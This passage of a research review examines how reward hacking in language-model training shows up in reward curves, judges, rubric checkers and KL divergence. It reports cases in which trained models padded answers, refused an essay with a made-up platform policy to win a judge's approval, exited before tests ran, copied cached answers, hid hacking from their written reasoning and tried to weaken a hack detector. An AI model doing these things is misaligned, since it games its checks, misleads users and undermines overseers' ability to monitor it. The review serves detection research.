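| Mean and spread of reward scores | Onset at step 200 | Not tested | Very weak: one prompt |
| Vision-language model with examples of failures | Part of a 9.5% disagreement with experts | The rest of that 9.5% | Moderate: 200 samples, known kinds of failure |
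| Comparing returned files with the originals | None in Countdown-Code, where every hack needs an edit | Possibly a correct solution in an edited file | Strong for this task, little use where hacks need no edits |
| Hack rate before training | Did not determine onset | Some policies with higher rates hacked later | Fairly strong against using it alone |
| SimHack simulator | Median onset off by 11.3% | Not scored as an alarm | Moderate: eight new recipes, same prompts and loophole |
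| MOP | Hacked responses were consistently outliers | About 1% before training, by design | Moderate: many datasets, but GPT-4 supplied the labels |

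## Reward curves and judge preferences as indicators

Every reinforcement learning run logs its proxy reward, and many teams also have a judge compare the new model's responses with the old one's. Both indicators depend on what the responses contain, which KL ignores. But they may not track the true reward any better than KL does, because training raises the proxy reward by design and can raise a judge's approval in the same way.

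### Why a rising reward fits both learning and hacking

In the prime-number example, the pass rate rose from 20% to 50% both for the policy that learned to solve the task and for the one that learned to write lookup tables, so the size of the rise didn't distinguish them. The shape of the curve doesn't help much either, because a policy can discover a correct method as suddenly as a trick.

### A rubric checker against a stronger panel

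Open-ended questions in medicine and science have no test suite, so some teams score responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A language model marks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way, with separate runs for medicine and science. In each field, one run used a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). All four runs used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but training never used its verdicts.

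To see what the model was learning, they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the checker credited only at the later checkpoint and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Checker and field | Share rejected, first comparison | Share rejected, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
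| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong checker finished at 0.316. Nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop at step 200, because the reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run.

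Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't solve the problem. The rejected share in the weak medical setting again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same. In about a third of the mistakes, the checker credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In most of the others, it credited something the response had only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

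The panel serves as a reference standard, but it can be wrong. On a separate set of expert-labeled responses, its unanimous rejections matched the experts' about as well as human graders match each other. Requiring unanimity makes the shares of rejected responses conservative. Each configuration had only one run, so the difference between the checkers is more reliable than the exact percentages.

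Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a KL divergence between the current policy with the rubric in its prompt and the same policy without it, rather than one that uses the starting policy as its reference. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt and measured how much less probable those responses were without it. The average estimates the forward KL per token. This KL shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt.

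Within each of the four runs, lower KL went with a higher panel score (absolute correlation between 0.91 and 0.97), and KL reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. This suggests that KL can be informative about quality when it measures distance to a description of a good answer, which KL from the starting policy does not. Even KL to such a description can't detect a problem that the rubric leaves out.

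### Which checker errors training exploits

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the true reward exactly by using access-control rules, which decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all and list every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible, and its true reward is highest when it cites those features and no others.

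A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained for 150 steps with the exact reward and with seven kinds of faulty checker. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two random seeds.

| Checker used in training | Final training score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, ignores surplus ones | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
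| Rewards finding the relevant features, ignores surplus ones | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 1.00 | 0.87 |

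The two checkers that ignored surplus features overrated padded explanations, which the policy could easily produce. The policy learned to exploit this during training. In runs with the first of these checkers, the average number of cited features rose from 5–6 to 7.5–8.6. In one late example, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered.

Other errors only slowed or stopped learning. When the checker looked only at the decision, almost every response received the maximum score. The training algorithm learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Random errors weakened the signal, and at 15% or more they left the policy worse than before training. The last three checkers in the table often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked responses correctly, so they did little harm.

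The reward curve fails Prentice's fourth condition here. Four runs ended with a training score of 1.00, but their true scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, depending on the checker. Predicting the true score therefore requires knowing which checker produced the training score. Picking runs by their training score would also have rejected both runs with the missing rule, even though they were among the better ones.

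Testing the checker alone was more informative. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The decision-only checker did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. The rate was 21% for the first padding-prone checker and 2–4% for the checkers with a missing rule. This error rate, combined with the share of steps that produced an update, tracked the loss of true reward. At the same error rate, checkers that overrated responses did more than twice as much damage as those that underrated them.

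The damage was smaller in a second implementation, which used different hardware and two model families. There, the first padding-prone checker lowered the true score relative to the exact reward in all ten runs, clearly in seven, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. The kind of error a checker makes therefore seems to predict the type of failure better than its severity.

### Agreement on a test set is not enough

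Teams often choose a judge by how well its scores agree with trusted scores on a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts how useful a judge will be in training. As in the earlier KL-penalty sweep, gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge and what happened to the gold score when policies trained against that judge. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

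| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising to a high level |
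| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

Static agreement also fails the fourth condition. The 4B judge that learned from the gold judge's reasoning and the 8B judge that didn't had almost the same agreement, but training against them had opposite results. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to hacking. This is probably because the test responses came from existing models, none of which had learned to exploit these judges.

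The high gold scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line that appeared to end the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned this kind of essay. The gold judge accepted the made-up policy and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The judge's instructions already warned about adversarial responses, and rewriting them to target this pattern didn't help.

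The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's. In creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. One of its tricks was to add made-up requirements to the user's request and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine.

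In this case, the gold score and the benchmark would both have risen with the training reward, even though a user who wanted an essay would have received a refusal.

### Judge acceptance and accuracy side by side

Training can affect human judgement in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made models' answers more convincing to human evaluators without making them more correct. Two studies from 2026 tested this with model judges on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose exact answers make accuracy easy to measure.

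Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then used DPO to train it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO and no KL penalty, against separate judges that stayed fixed during training. The judges received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The next table shows Zhou's result in the first row and a selection of Wang's below it.

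| Policy and judge | Judge acceptance, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, judging itself | 72% → 94% | 21% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B Qwen judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B Llama judge | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B Qwen judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B Qwen judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B Qwen judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
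| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7B Qwen judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in every row without any rise in accuracy. Most of the wrong answers were ordinary solutions with a mistake. Wang's 7B judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

To test whether the judge was the cause, both studies repeated training with the exact answer as the reward. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy then rose by 3 points, and the judge's overestimate of accuracy did not grow during training. In Wang's, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may mean that it couldn't learn much in 150 steps.

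Judge acceptance fails the fourth condition even when the judge never changes. Zhou's acceptance rates imply that about 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct before training, but only 21% afterwards, so acceptance became weaker evidence of a correct answer. The same acceptance rate can also correspond to different accuracy under different judges. Wang's small policy reached 91% acceptance with both 3B judges, but its accuracy was 25% with one and 11% with the other.

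A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate, so the gap has less room to grow when the policy is more accurate. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy started at 84%, and the gap ended at only 9 points. Chance also affects the gap. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose well ahead of accuracy in only three of five runs.

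Wang also measured KL from the starting policy, in nats per response, when hacking began, defined as when the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. For the small policy with the 3B Qwen judge, KL at that point was between 5.0 and 7.3 nats. For the larger policy with the 7B judge, it was between 13.5 and 15.8 nats in the two runs with usable measurements. An alarm set at 10 nats would have gone off after hacking began for the small policy and before it began for the larger one.

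The judge may be the main reason for this difference. With the 7B judge, Wang detected no difference between the two policies in KL at onset, although the estimate was imprecise. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for two policy sizes. The narrow ranges suggest that an engineer could calibrate a KL alarm for one judge and recipe, but these figures don't show whether it would also go off in runs without reward hacking.

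### What better judges and held-out scores catch

Judges still have some use as indicators, and stronger ones resist hacking better in several of these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong checker kept the rejected share of new credits below 30%, and Wang found that the larger judge in each model family accepted fewer of the policy's new wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training also tended to resist hacking better during it. But size alone does not predict resistance well across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the acceptance rate for wrong answers ended 37% of the way from its starting value to 100% for the Qwen judge, 67% for the Llama judge and 85% for the OLMo judge.

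Giving the judge the correct answer removes most of the problem. If no correct answer is available, the judge can work out its own first. Zhou's 4B judge accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and check it. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. The judge could already solve the problems but tended to accept the answer it was shown.

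The same idea worked as a training reward. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that exactly matched its own, it rejected all of the roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, solving the problem first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge overstate quality even more, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays.

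An engineer can also compare the training score with the score from a judge held out of training, which is more informative than either score alone. A rising training score could mean learning or hacking, and a flat held-out score could mean hacking or a failure to learn. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the policy is probably learning something that only the training scorer rewards.

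The runs by Arunkumar and colleagues show how well comparing the training score with a second score can work when the second score is exact. In four of the 15 runs, the training score ended at least 0.23 above the true score, and all four had a lower true score than before training. In six runs, the two scores were within 0.04 of each other, and the true score ended above 0.80. (These gaps come from evaluations during training, so they differ somewhat from the differences between the columns of the table.) In the remaining five, the training score was at least 0.15 *below* the true score; three of those policies had got worse and two had improved a lot. A large positive gap was therefore a good sign that the policy had got worse, but a negative gap was little help, because it could come from random noise or a harmless difference in scale.

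Zhou's judge already overstated accuracy by 51 points before any training, so an engineer should track changes in the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy, not the gap's size. Both scorers should be given the same responses. Wang's training curves came from random samples, while the held-out tests used the policy's most probable answer. In 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points on random samples but by only 3.5 points on its most probable answers, and the smaller gain could be chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. Using one scorer on random samples and the other on most probable answers would therefore have produced a changing gap without any hacking.

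### When both scorers share an error

The gap measures only the errors on which the two scorers differ. Zhou had other judges score the same answers from the self-trained policy, so we can estimate what an engineer would have seen with each judge as the held-out scorer. The figures below use acceptance rates from one of Zhou's runs and the average accuracies.

| Held-out scorer | Its pass rate, before → after | Training judge's pass rate minus this one, before → after |
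|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 21% → 20% | 51 → 72 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% → 58% | 18 → 33 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% → 80% | 7 → 12 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% → 93% | −9 → −1 points |

The gap grows by 21 points with exact matching but by only 5 with the 14B judge from the policy's own family. That judge's pass rate rises by 15 points, which looks like real progress. The Llama judge is a better choice because its pass rate hardly moves and the gap grows by 15 points. Gemma comes from a different developer than Qwen, but it would still have been reassuring as a held-out scorer. An engineer could not choose between these judges without knowing the correct answers.

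Combining judges gave limited protection. When the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, they still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then used this unanimous vote as the training reward, and the share of wrong answers that passed it rose from 41% to 73%. The 14B judge, which was not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Wang, however, found that wrong answers that policies had learned to write for the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly worked on a Llama judge, while those for the larger Qwen judges partly worked. Hacks against a weak judge may therefore be easier to catch with a different judge.

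Scorers can also make the same error without sharing weights, if they follow the same instructions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong checker, the training reward and the panel's score rose together. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's responses on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 2.9 for conciseness and 1.0 overall.

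The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Longer responses with more claims could therefore score better even as the number of false claims rose. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things to include, so the strongly checked policy's rising score there was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The judges without a rubric aren't neutral either, since they were instructed to count false claims and mark down padding, though accuracy and concision are reasonable things to want from medical advice.

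In this run, the gap between scorers fails the first condition as well as the fourth. Training hardly changed the gap, although it changed the quality of the responses. A small gap therefore does not rule out hacking, however many models are on the panel.

Even when an exact formula is used for scoring, reward hacking can go undetected if the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on real access-control policies held out of training. The model that had learned to pad its explanations still padded them just as much. It got the highest overall score, 0.78, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the models trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. Its explanations contained 97% of the features that mattered, and on these policies the formula penalised the surplus features too lightly to offset that. Of the features it cited, 70%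 mattered, compared with 75% for the models trained on the exact reward, but this difference was not visible in the combined score.

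## Cases from large training runs and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task so that they could measure the hacking. Engineers working on a large training run or a commercial product usually have only a score to watch, and they learn about a hack only if something prompts them to investigate. For each published case, we should therefore ask what the indicators showed at the time and what exposed the hack.

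### Anthropic's production coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training. They picked environments with known weaknesses. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer, or add a file that rewrites the test report. The researchers told the model about such exploits in advance, through synthetic documents or the prompt.

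The researchers could count the hacks because they knew the exploits. In runs where the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the hack rate exceeded 99%. The reward would have looked excellent, since every successful hack passes the tests. In runs without such a prompt, scores on separate evaluations for deception and sabotage rose sharply when the model learned to hack. Those evaluations would have warned of the hacking here, but in other runs hacking may not lead to deception or sabotage.

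The model also tried to weaken a reward-hacking detector 12% of the time when the researchers asked it to help write the detector's code. A team takes this risk when it lets the model under training build its own monitor. KL mostly avoids the risk because a short program computes it from probabilities.

The researchers wanted to study what happens after a model learns to hack, so they chose vulnerable environments and supplied the exploits. The 99% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often commercial training produces hacks.

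Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the training made the reasoning an unreliable indicator of hacking without reducing the hacking.

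### Code that overwhelmed a judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding a contact or rescheduling a meeting. Its checker compares every state-changing action with a reference solution. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text such as the body of an email.

They also used the checker as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the agent exploited it in the search tasks. These tasks need only one action that the checker examines, the message giving the user the answer, so success depended heavily on how the judge evaluated that message. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them.

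In one example, a user asked which contact appeared most often in their calendar. The agent promised an answer but then wrote a long, convoluted block of template code with nested conditions and never named anyone. Its reasoning just before the message looked normal, with a plan to count the events for each contact and pick the highest. The problem was obvious from the message, but a monitor that read only this reasoning would have had little reason to object.

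Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later runs. They report neither a hack rate nor KL values for the exploit. KL might well have detected it, because a language model would rarely send a user a page of broken template code. But the agent was also learning to use the phone's apps, and nobody has published how far that alone would have moved it from the reference policy.

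A good test result would not have ruled the exploit out. On 450 hand-labelled attempts at the benchmark by various models, 99% of those the checker accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for a language model judging everything by itself. As in the controlled studies of judges, accuracy on that kind of sample is weak evidence of how well a checker will perform once a policy trains against it.

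### Prompts that improved only the score

Reward hacking can occur without training a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running automatic prompt optimisation for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. One language model rewrites the instructions of another, the system scores the results, often with a judge, and a program keeps the version that scores best. New instructions change the probabilities of the model's responses, so they produce a new policy even though the weights stay fixed.

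In all of the incidents below, the score moved in the right direction.

| Incident | What the score showed | Evidence that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents opened cached result files and copied the expected answers | 100% on 47 contract cases | The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools |
| The optimiser replaced a code judge's rubric with a placeholder | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points | A human audit found the missing rubric |
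| The optimiser filled explanations with words that the judge favoured | Pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent had become no more precise at finding defects |
| The optimiser deleted correct tax rules to agree with a wrong label | Agreement with the labels improved | A data-loading bug had reversed some of the reviewers' decisions |

The placeholder scored best because of an error-handling rule. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, and the scoring code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Suppose people rated four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rated them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error would be 1.25 points, but giving every program a 3 would reduce it to 0.5. Looking at the individual ratings would have revealed the problem, because they were all identical.

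Some of the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% may come from a change in which cases counted. The compliance suites, where a judge scored the reasoning, had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single number of cases below 20 can give both percentages. For example, 23.1% could be 3 of 13, and 80.0% could be 12 of 15.

Wahi did not measure KL, but its rough size can be inferred. In the first incident, nobody had changed the agent to make it copy answers. It copied them because the files were there, so its KL from the starting policy would have been zero. A KL certificate fails in this situation because the reference policy itself hacks whenever it gets the chance. The keyword incident would probably have produced a large KL, because every explanation opened with the same unusual boilerplate. A legitimate instruction to begin every report with a standard legal notice would have produced a large KL too.

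A mistake in writing one of the 47 cases exposed the copied answers. The agent could pass that case only by flagging a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. A canary should produce almost no false alarms if its answer is strange enough. It can't detect hacks that don't involve reading the answers, including the other three in the table, and an agent could evade it by deliberately failing that case.

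### How small held-out sets mislead

Wahi's system also holds back some cases from the optimiser and warns if the score rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. Most of the held-out sets contain only four to eight cases. If a genuine improvement fixes 10% of all cases and breaks none, a random set of eight has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing none of the fixed cases, so the warning would go off almost half the time. With 19 cases, the chance is still 14%.

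The largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points (nine cases) on the training set and 10.5 points (two cases) on the held-out set. Wahi treats this agreement as evidence of real improvement. Rerunning a suite without any change typically moved its result by up to one case, so the held-out gain is encouraging but not much larger than the noise.

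Improving the judge was harder than checking it. Over four rounds, Wahi rewrote a code judge's rubric with stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, but exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 25 of 54 code directories to 23. Telling the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement to 28. That is a net gain of only three directories, based on single runs, and a model calibrated on human ratings had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

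### No published KL next to a hack count

No laboratory appears to have published KL values alongside a count of hacks from a large training run. Wang measured KL at the onset of judge hacking, and Li and colleagues compared exploitable rewards, but both studies used models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Studies that use small testbeds, such as the one by Khalifa and colleagues, count hacks exactly but do not report KL.

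Some published hack rates for large models come without KL measurements. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. If V3 had been the reference policy, the increase would require a KL of at least 0.31 nats per response. Learning to write long chains of reasoning could easily add many times that amount, so R1-Zero's total KL, if published, would be weak evidence of how often it hacks.

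The lack of published cases is only weak evidence about KL. Laboratories may monitor KL every day and find it useful but not publish the results, because they have commercial reasons to keep their training curves private. Teams that train without a KL penalty may not compute it at all. Laboratories also haven't published the opposite case, a large run in which KL stayed flat while the number of counted hacks multiplied.

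The gap matters more for engineers outside the laboratories. As far as the public record shows, the advice that a KL spike often signals reward hacking is based on small experiments and practitioners' experience. These engineers can't check the advice against a large run or use one to choose a threshold.

### Hacks that nobody noticed

Even a large collection of cases with KL values would have a selection problem, because a hack becomes a published case only after someone notices it. Suppose 100 training runs involve hacking and KL spikes in 30 of them. Engineers inspect every run with a spike and find all 30 hacks. They find ten of the other 70 by chance. KL spiked in 30 of the 40 known cases, so spikes seem to accompany 75% of hacks, although the true figure is 30%. An indicator will look better in case reports the more engineers rely on it to choose which runs to inspect.

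The collection of cases includes no false alarms, meaning runs where KL spiked without reward hacking. Suppose KL spiked in 30 runs with hacking, and another 900 runs had no hacking. If KL also spiked in nine of those 900, 77% of spikes would indicate hacking, but if it spiked in 450, only 6% would. The collection would be the same in both situations, so it can't show how reliably a spike indicates hacking.

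Wahi comes closest to giving a denominator for the number of hacks. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the system's safeguards recorded 13 rejected or reversed changes. Six of these simply lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two more broke a limit on the number of examples that was stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions. At most five look like hacks or steps towards one, including the placeholder rubric, which the selection program had promoted before a person caught it. Wahi warns against using these incidents to estimate how common each failure is, since nobody searched for failures systematically.

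*EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling hack rates from different reports because they depend on the task and on the tools around the model. It asks each report to state what counts as one unit, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how hacks were identified, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. To evaluate KL as a warning sign of hacking, a laboratory would also have to report the KL curves, with their unit and reference policy, and include the runs in which an audit found no hacking.

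## Validation across many training changes

An engineer who chooses between training recipes by their KL is relying on trial-level surrogacy, the assumption that a training change's effect on KL predicts its effect on hacking. Testing this assumption requires measuring both effects across many training changes. Researchers have begun to run this kind of test on AI products, using a judge's score as the surrogate, but nobody appears to have published one for KL and hacking.

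### Why agreement on outputs is not enough

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, studies a decision that product teams often face. A team has rewritten a prompt or swapped a model, and the new version scores better on a fixed set of tasks. The team can release the change, drop it, or run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results.

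Teams usually validate a judge by checking that it agrees with people about single responses, or that it ranks different models as people do. Neither check measures the effects of changes. In the paper's running example, a customer support agent, the judge decides whether a reply resolves the problem, but the outcome that matters is whether the customer avoids both a human agent and a second contact within seven days. Even if the judge is right about nearly every reply, a change that raises the judge's scores might not help customers, perhaps because the new replies are correct but too long to read.

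Schultzberg proves that unit-level surrogacy can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa. An example of the first case has four equally likely changes, each of which affects the outcome Y only through the surrogate S, so all of Prentice's conditions hold within each change.

| Change | Effect on S | Effect on Y of one unit of S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
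| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Y is equally likely to rise or fall whether a change moves S by 1 or by 2, so the effect on S doesn't help predict the effect on Y. The same would be true of KL if hacking rose with KL under some training recipes and fell with it under others.

For the other direction, suppose each change adds the same amount to S as to Y, and each unit also has independent noise in both. If the amount is 1, a treated unit and an untreated one can both have an S of 0.5, but their expected values of Y are 1 and 0. The treatment still predicts Y once S is known, so Prentice's fourth condition fails. The noise averages out over many units, however, and each change has exactly the same effect on S as on Y.

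In medicine, the two levels often give different results. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), a simulation study of surrogates for survival times, notes that the individual-level association is often large while the trial-level association falls short of the accepted thresholds.

### Noise and uneven judges

Even a good surrogate can look poor if the effects are measured imprecisely. In the support example, the true R² between effects is 0.6. The true effects on the judge's score have a variance of 4 across changes, and measurement noise adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the customer outcome, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so only 50% is real. Independent noise increases the variances but not the covariance, and the observed R² is therefore

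0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from each observed variance before computing R².

A judge that is less accurate on one of the two versions causes a different problem, because more data doesn't help. Suppose the old version is right on 63% of tasks and the new one on 65%. The judge accepts 5% of wrong answers from both, but accepts 90% of the old version's right answers and only 87% of the new version's. The measured pass rates are

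- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. If the judge had been equally accurate on both versions, the measured improvement would only have shrunk to 1.7 points. A team needs human labels on outputs from both versions to detect a difference in the judge's accuracy.

An audit of hacks can fail in the same way. If a new recipe raises the true hack rate from 10% to 14% and makes the hacks subtler, an auditor who caught 90% of the old hacks might catch only 60% of the new ones. The measured rate would then fall from 9% to 8.4%.

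### Audits after the rule is in use

Schultzberg derives a release rule from the relationship between effects. The team releases a change without a test if its score rises enough that the chance it does nothing or causes harm is at most 10%, and drops a change if its score falls by a similarly safe margin. Everything else goes to an A/B test. With the true R² of 0.6, the thresholds are +2.94 and −3.02 points, and the rule settles only about a fifth of changes without a test.

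Once the rule is in use, the team stops measuring outcomes for the changes it releases, which are the ones where a mistake does harm. In one simulation, large gains in the judge's score stop helping customers partway through, as they would if developers had learned to game the judge. The team still releases about 19 of every 150 candidate changes under the rule, and 31% of those have no benefit or do harm, compared with the promised 10%. The remaining A/B tests mostly cover changes with middling scores, so a monitor that uses only those tests detects the failure in 1.7% of runs. When the team also tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, the monitor detects the failure in 96% of runs.

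The same would apply to KL. If engineers audited only high-KL runs, they would miss any reward hacking that had begun to appear in low-KL runs.

### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed visitors different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment.

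The R² between the judge's effects and the click effects was only 0.023, even after correcting for noise. Noise does not explain the weak relationship, since an estimated 93% of the variance in the judge's effects and 74% of the variance in the click effects was real. The threshold for using a headline untested was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100, so under the rule, every change had to go to a live test.

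This result is useful because the method detected a poor surrogate and did not rely on it. It doesn't show that judges can't predict clicks, since this judge was rating clarity and a headline can attract clicks by being vague.

### Calibrating a judge on trusted labels

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, instead learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into trusted ones, then check the conversion separately on each new policy.

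The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models, and five policies: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and a deliberately unhelpful policy. GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores, and GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, was the judge. The conversion is a curve fitted to the prompts that have both scores. It also takes response length as an input because judges tend to overrate long answers.

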